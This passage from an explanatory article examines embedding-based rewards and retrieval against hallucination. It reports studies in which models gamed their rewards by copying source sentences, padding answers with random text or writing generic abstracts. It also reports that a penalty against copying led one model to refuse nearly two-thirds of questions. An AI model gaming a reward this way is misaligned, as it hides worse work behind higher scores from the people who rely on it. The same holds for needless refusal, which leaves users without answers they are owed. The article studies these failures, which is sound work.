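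With this reward alone, the generated abstracts had an average similarity of 0.56 to the real ones, higher than the 0.54 that real abstracts have to each other. But they were less useful as training data than abstracts from a version that also had to follow its prompt, whose average similarity was only 0.47. A GPT-2 model correctly predicted 36.9% of the tokens in real abstracts when trained on the first set, and 38.3% when trained on the second.

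A generated abstract can score higher than a typical real one. Suppose the reward is a text's average cosine similarity to the real abstracts, and every embedding has length 1. The reward is then the dot product of the text's embedding with **m**, the average of the real abstracts' embeddings. Real abstracts score ‖**m**‖² on average, but a text whose embedding points in exactly the direction of **m** scores ‖**m**‖. If the real abstracts average 0.54, that text scores about 0.73. The reward is highest for a text that resembles the average abstract, whether or not it describes a coherent study. Xu and colleagues didn't measure factuality, and a synthetic abstract has no real study to check it against.

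The pharmacy would avoid this particular problem by comparing each explanation with one leaflet. But in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with a reward that compares each answer with a single reference answer still wrote generic text. This reward, BERTScore, compares the embeddings of individual tokens in the two answers, and was one of the baselines for the team's proposed reward model. When asked to categorise several AI technologies, the model trained on BERTScore defined each one instead.

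GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 5, and the average for a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 3.21 to 2.47 after this training. The average for a 3-billion-parameter model fell only from 3.59 to 3.49, and human raters saw almost no change. Factuality was one of several criteria in the overall rating, so these figures don't show whether the answers became less accurate. The reward also rose little during training, which suggests the model got too little guidance from it rather than learning to exploit it.

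Similarity worked better for explaining answers to Italian medical school entrance exams. *Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025) compared each generated explanation with a tutor's. Explanations tend to have similar embeddings, so the reward was the similarity to the tutor's explanation minus the similarity to an average explanation, multiplied by 4. An explanation with a similarity of 0.90 to the tutor's and 0.70 to the average would earn 0.8. A separate reward gave 1 point for the right multiple-choice answer.

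Judge models preferred explanations from the model trained on the similarity reward to those from a model trained on word overlap. The gap of 47 Elo points corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. But accuracy on reasoning questions was nearly the same, at 0.581 and 0.580. The abstract claims that the similarity reward made explanations more faithful, but the judges rated logic, clarity, completeness and focus, and nobody checked the individual statements in the explanations. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still game the reward.

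Two other papers report that models did so, though the evidence is stronger in one of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* uses a multilingual encoder, which might give a high score to text that mixes Tibetan and Chinese. The researchers added a reward for using a single script because the model often produced mixed text without it. However, in a comparison that also rewarded word overlap, removing the single-script reward cut similarity from 0.62 to 0.23. The mixed text evidently didn't score well, so this looks more like unstable training than a successful exploit.

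*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports the stronger case. A model rewarded for correct answers to maths problems and for varied responses learned to give the answer and then add random text. Multiplying the diversity reward by the response's cosine similarity to the question led the model to add random text that was superficially related to the question.

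Embedding rewards have also done poorly outside free-form writing. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared four ways of using language models to reward agents in games, web tasks and robot control. The worst method based the reward on how similar the embedding of the agent's situation was to the embedding of a written goal.

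These experiments show that embedding rewards can favour generic or irrelevant text, but none of them trains a model on similarity to a source alone and then checks each claim in its output. The argument that such rewards can fail to penalise wrong doses therefore still depends on the detection results.

### Copying as a way to raise a faithfulness score

Models can also game rewards that check for support directly. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, using the share of sentences that a checker found to be supported as the reward. A sentence copied from the passages nearly always passes. On one dataset, sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied.

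If s_c is the share of copied sentences that pass, s_a is the share of the model's own sentences that pass, and ρ is the proportion of copied sentences, the reward is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

For example, if 98% of copied sentences and 90% of the model's own sentences pass, an answer that copies 40% of its sentences scores 0.932 on average. Copying everything raises the average score to 0.98, although the model has become no better at writing supported sentences.

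The table shows the team's results from training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. The last column is the share of expected short answers that the model's responses contained.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
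| With a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Without a penalty, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers became much less useful. This is stronger evidence of reward hacking than the film study provides, because the team also measured the original model and can show what training changed.

### What the defences cost

With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. Answers also contained more sentences that the checker would accept based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Refusals rose much more in the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, from 5% to 44% of questions on average across five datasets.

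Xu and colleagues found in preliminary tests that a stronger KL penalty didn't solve their problem either, because it discouraged the model from learning to resemble the private documents at all. The penalty restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. In the pharmacy example, β = 0.05 works well, but finding that value requires another way to measure accuracy.

Penalising one exploit can lead the model to another. With the copying penalty, Qwen3.5-9B copied far less but refused nearly two-thirds of the questions.

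Jeong and colleagues recommend using several rewards at once, so that each limits how far the model can exploit the others. P4LM, which combines them, had a slightly lower entailment score than the model trained on entailment alone (0.71 against 0.76). But the human ratings cover only the single-reward models, so they don't show whether the combination fixed the problem. The weights are also hard to set because the scores have very different ranges. Precision had a weight of 2 and personalization a weight of 1, but if training used the same scales as the published results, P4LM's gain in precision added about 0.3 to the reward and its gain in personalization added about 6.3.

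The results are more encouraging when the second reward targets a known exploit. For example, Chen and colleagues at Meta used a relevance reward to discourage padding. Xu and colleagues gave no reward to texts that GPT-4o rated as failing to follow the prompt, but calling a large model for every text loses much of the speed advantage of embeddings.

An added judge can have its own weaknesses. Li and colleagues also trained a model on a general-purpose reward model, and its answers grew from 194 words to 710. GPT-4's average rating rose from 3.59 to 3.99, but the human rating fell from 3.21 to 2.55.

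Pham and colleagues instead changed which sentences earn a reward. A sentence gets credit only if the model didn't copy it, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. The credit is 0 if the checker's probability of support is 0.5 or lower, 0.58 at a probability of 0.75, and 1 at certainty. Training compares each sentence with all the sentences in eight sampled answers, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer.

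Across 20 combinations of models and datasets, this training cut the unsupported share of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported sentences they wrote themselves by a median of 46%. Human annotators found that 24.8% of the sentences from the trained Llama-3.1-8B were unsupported, down from 33.2% before training. The main drawback is that models refuse less often even when the passages don't contain the answer. A close paraphrase also counts as the model's own sentence.

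Other defences limit particular exploits. A binary reward gives a model nothing to gain from padding its output, and running probes on a frozen copy of the model prevents it from raising its score by changing its own activations. Neither helps if the checker or probe accepts a false statement.

Best-of-n sampling avoids training, but the selection can favour false responses. In the pharmacy example, a copy with the wrong dose is selected whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The selected explanation is correct about 92% of the time when n is 8, about 53% when n is 64, and less than 1% when n is 500. Keeping n small therefore limits these errors, although users still have to wait for several responses.

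*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a real case from mathematical reasoning in which a long, wrong answer with many detailed steps scored higher than 99.8% of all responses. According to the paper, larger samples make this problem worse because they contain more elaborate responses. Its remedy is a "caution" score that identifies responses unlike those in the training data. The score flagged the wrong answer, probably because the answer didn't follow the required format. The score would be less likely to flag the 50 mg instruction, which looks like an ordinary sentence from a leaflet.

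## How far retrieved documents prevent hallucination

The most common use of embeddings against hallucination is retrieval, where the system only has to find text on the right topic by comparing distances between embeddings. A pharmacy's chatbot can use embeddings to find the leaflet about a medicine, and the language model then reads the dose from the leaflet. The encoder places "5 mg" and "50 mg" almost together, but this matters less here because the system doesn't use distance to judge whether the answer is true.

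Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) usually works like this:

1. Developers cut the documents into short passages, such as 100 words each.
2. An encoder turns each passage into an embedding, and the system stores the embeddings in an index.
3. When a user asks a question, the system embeds the question too.
4. It finds the k passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, where k might be five.
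5. It puts these passages in the prompt with the question, and the language model writes an answer from them.

Many systems combine step 4 with BM25, the keyword search that Chen and colleagues used in their training reward. Some also add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and puts the candidates in a better order.

### Evidence that retrieval helps

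In *EVER*, Kang, Ni and Yao (2023) had models write 183 biographies with and without web search results in the prompt. Retrieval raised factual precision from 36.8% to 79.4% for Llama 2 7B and from 71.8% to 92.7% for GPT-3.5, so the share of unsupported claims fell by about two-thirds for the weaker model and three-quarters for the stronger one. The measure favours retrieval somewhat, because it checks claims against reference text that may resemble the search results.

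More recent evidence is consistent with this. In the chemistry tests by Polat and colleagues, databases greatly reduced formula errors, though those checks looked up compounds and didn't search by embedding. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 law students each completed two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and Vincent did so without introducing more hallucinations. However, Vincent differs from the alternatives in more than retrieval, so the trial can't isolate the effect of retrieval.

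### When the search misses the right passage

Retrieval can't help if the search doesn't find the evidence. Researchers measure this with recall, the share of relevant documents that appear in the results. Recall@10 counts only the first ten results.

Embedding search often does badly on subjects unlike its training data. The review *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) concludes that it consistently does worse than BM25 on such subjects. Further training can help, but it can also make some retrieval worse in ways that are easy to miss. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical support assistant at a government agency. Training its encoder on past support tickets raised recall@10 for tickets from 66% to 85%, but lowered it for documents from 88% to 85%. The team noticed the decline only after building a separate test for documents.

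There is also a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a search that should be able to return any set of k documents from a collection of n, given the right question. They require every document in the set to have a similarity to the question at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. If the embeddings have length 1 and d entries, this is possible only if

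C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The reason is that each set needs its own question embedding. Any two of these must be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart can fit in d dimensions.

With γ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 11^d. A collection of 46 documents has 1,035 possible pairs, so it needs at least three dimensions, since 11² is only 121 and 11³ is 1,331. For a million documents, being able to return any set of 100 requires at least 425 dimensions, and any set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000.

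These are minimums, and the real requirements are higher. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the answers, they needed about 18 dimensions to return every pair from 100 documents, although the formula gives a minimum of 4. But most RAG systems don't need to return every possible set. A question about one medicine can be answered from a few passages in one leaflet. The limit matters more for questions that combine unrelated conditions, such as which medicines a patient can take once a day, while pregnant and without food.

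To test real encoders, the researchers built a dataset called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. Each question asks who likes a certain thing, and exactly two descriptions are relevant. The best embedding models struggled to reach 20% recall even with 100 results, while BM25 was almost perfect. But in a version with only 46 documents, BM25's score fell by 89% when the researchers replaced the words in the documents with synonyms.

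The mathematical limit probably doesn't cause the failure on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-document version, yet encoders with thousands of dimensions still did poorly on it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause by keeping the document embeddings fixed and calculating a good embedding for each question from the list of its relevant documents. These embeddings achieved at least 95% recall on nearly all of 20 datasets, while actual encoders rarely exceeded 50%, even after training on similar questions.

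The encoders mostly failed to generalise. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions often share few keywords with the relevant documents, a trained 4-billion-parameter encoder had a recall of 98% on its training questions but 25% on new ones. The 95% figure is an upper limit that encoders may be unable to reach, because calculating it required the answers. Wikum and colleagues also proved that, for one artificial task, a small network could produce perfect question embeddings, but a broad class of training methods would take exponentially long to find that network.

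One remedy is to store several embeddings for each text, typically one per token, and match them individually. After training, one such model had a recall of 99.8% on new LIMIT questions, compared with 6.8% for the 4-billion-parameter encoder. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some tasks a single embedding must be exponentially large, while a set of embeddings can be far smaller.

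### When the passages don't contain the answer

A search always returns its closest passages, even if none of them answers the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because it could mean Paris, Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

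In one study, retrieved passages made models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 19%. Part of this drop is desirable, because the models also answered more questions correctly. But when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer a question, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

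When the retrieved passages were insufficient, models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly, sometimes because they had learned the missing fact in training or guessed it. Making them abstain on all such questions would therefore be too strict. Joren and colleagues combined a sufficiency check with the model's confidence in its answer, and had the system abstain when the combined score was too low. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions it answered by 2–10%.

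A simple instruction may also work. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When he removed the passages with the answer and left only related ones, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. His test was probably easier than the earlier study's, since many of that study's questions required several facts and its passages contained only some of them.

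### When the model misreads a good passage

A model can contradict the retrieved text or add to it, even when the right text is in its prompt. In RAGTruth, human annotators found unsupported content in 34.9% of the test responses, which came from 2023 models.

The best-known measurements of commercial systems come from law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three legal research tools whose makers had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucination. They counted a response as hallucinated if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or cited no source for its main points. The last three columns show how many of each tool's hallucinations involved each cause, and some involved more than one.

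| Tool | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Poor retrieval | Inapplicable source | Reasoning error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 18% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 17% | 62% | 34% | 34% | 49% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 25% | 20% | 23% | 61% |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The three tools that use retrieval, Westlaw, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, all hallucinated less often, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mainly because it gave so few complete answers. When incomplete responses are excluded, about 45% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

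Westlaw's errors often occurred even though the retrieved text seemed relevant. For example, it cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court decided. In another answer, it presented a company's announcement about its own policy as the court's ruling. Westlaw also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

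These rates are out of date. Magesh and colleagues tested the tools between March and May 2024, and LLRX (2026) advises caution because the products appear to be older versions. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rates don't represent typical use.

A newer test had better results. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 legal questions to three specialised tools and ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Accuracy was 78–81% for the specialised tools and 80% for ChatGPT, and all four beat a group of lawyers working without AI. The specialised tools cited better sources than ChatGPT, but three of the four systems did much worse on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

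Neither Lexis+ AI nor Westlaw took part in the Vals AI benchmark, so its results aren't evidence that either improved. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, which may have made the results look better than the market as a whole.

### When the source itself is wrong

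A model can also copy an error from a retrieved passage. In law, the usual problem is an outdated source. Lexis+ AI described a rule on searching cars as valid and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it. The pharmacy would have the same problem if it kept a leaflet after the recommended dose changed. The old and new leaflets would have nearly identical embeddings, so the search wouldn't reliably pick the current one. Storing dates and removing old versions would be more reliable.

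Setiawan tested this kind of error by changing the answer in a relevant passage, for example by replacing the name of a song's singer, Tami Lynn, with Anne Archer. None of the other four passages contained the answer, so nothing in the prompt contradicted the change. With the instruction to abstain, the models still answered 41.6% of the questions, although they had almost always abstained when the answer was missing. Of these answers, 63% repeated the false answer and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made little difference.

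The instruction fails because it tells the model to check whether the passages contain enough information, and the altered passage does. A context with a wrong answer can be sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition.

Setiawan also had each model answer from memory and abstain if it was confident in an answer that differed from the one based on the passages. This cut the share of questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers when the passages were accurate. This loss is hard to avoid because people use retrieval when they don't trust the model's memory. An entailment check between the remembered answer and the passages kept more correct answers, but it failed when the model's memory contained the same error as the passage.

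All three models were small, and stronger models may be better at detecting such errors. They would still have difficulty with facts they never learned, such as a company's current prices.

### Checking and repairing the answer

Some systems check the answer against the evidence after writing it. EVER, the 2023 method by Kang and colleagues, checks each sentence before writing the next so that an early mistake doesn't lead to more. The model lists the names, dates and other details in the sentence, turns each into a yes/no question and looks for evidence. If the evidence contradicts a detail, the model corrects it. If there is no evidence either way, the model rewrites the sentence, and if the problem remains, it adds the warning "not sure".

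Retrieved evidence improved factual precision more than checking alone did. When Llama 2 7B checked its biographies from memory, precision rose from 36.8% to 46.7%, and when it checked them against search results, precision rose to 76.9%. Using search results only to write gave 79.4%, and using them to check as well raised this to 86.4%. For GPT-3.5, adding the check raised precision less, from 92.7% to 95.8%.

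These scores don't measure how many correct statements the checking removed. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) measured this on RAGTruth. A trained detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test responses as containing unsupported content. A program then split the flagged responses into 7,926 claims, and a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each one. Claims with a probability below 50% went to the repair step.

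The researchers could match 6,921 of the claims to the human annotations. The verifier flagged 2,584 of these as unsupported, but only 1,035 were, a precision of 0.401. It caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims.

Deleting every flagged claim would therefore remove three supported claims for every two unsupported ones. The share of unsupported claims would fall from 17% to about 4%, but 27% of the supported claims would be lost too. Precision is still only 0.464 when the threshold is lowered from 50% to 10%.

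As with self-checking, the problem gets worse as models improve. If the verifier kept the same error rates on text where only 5% of claims were unsupported, its precision would fall to about 14%, so about six of every seven claims it flagged would be supported.

The pipeline edited 83.5% of the flagged responses that human annotators had considered clean. These edits affected only about 8% of all clean responses in the test set, because the detector had not flagged most of them. Checking the whole response first with a fairly accurate detector therefore helps prevent unnecessary edits, although this detector also missed 203 responses with real errors.

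The team compared three kinds of repair. One response stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source mentioned only the possible prison term. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison". The system rejected rewrites that added names, numbers or dates not in the source. The table shows the share of claims that remained after repair and the share of responses that three language models judged to contain a hallucination.

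| Repair | Claims kept | Qwen-2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace it with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite it | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but their estimates of the improvement differed. Deletion reduced hallucinated responses by 39 points according to Qwen and by 4 according to Gemma. Qwen's estimate may be the largest partly because Qwen also chose which claims to repair. Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

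The judge models were also far too strict. Human annotators found hallucinations in 81% of the original responses. Of the responses the annotators considered clean, Qwen marked only 26% as clean and Gemma only 2%. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

Keeping more claims isn't always better. In one restaurant description, the system replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a source sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming", and this counted as keeping the claim. Nobody rated whether the repaired responses were still useful, so the study can't show which kind of repair readers would prefer.
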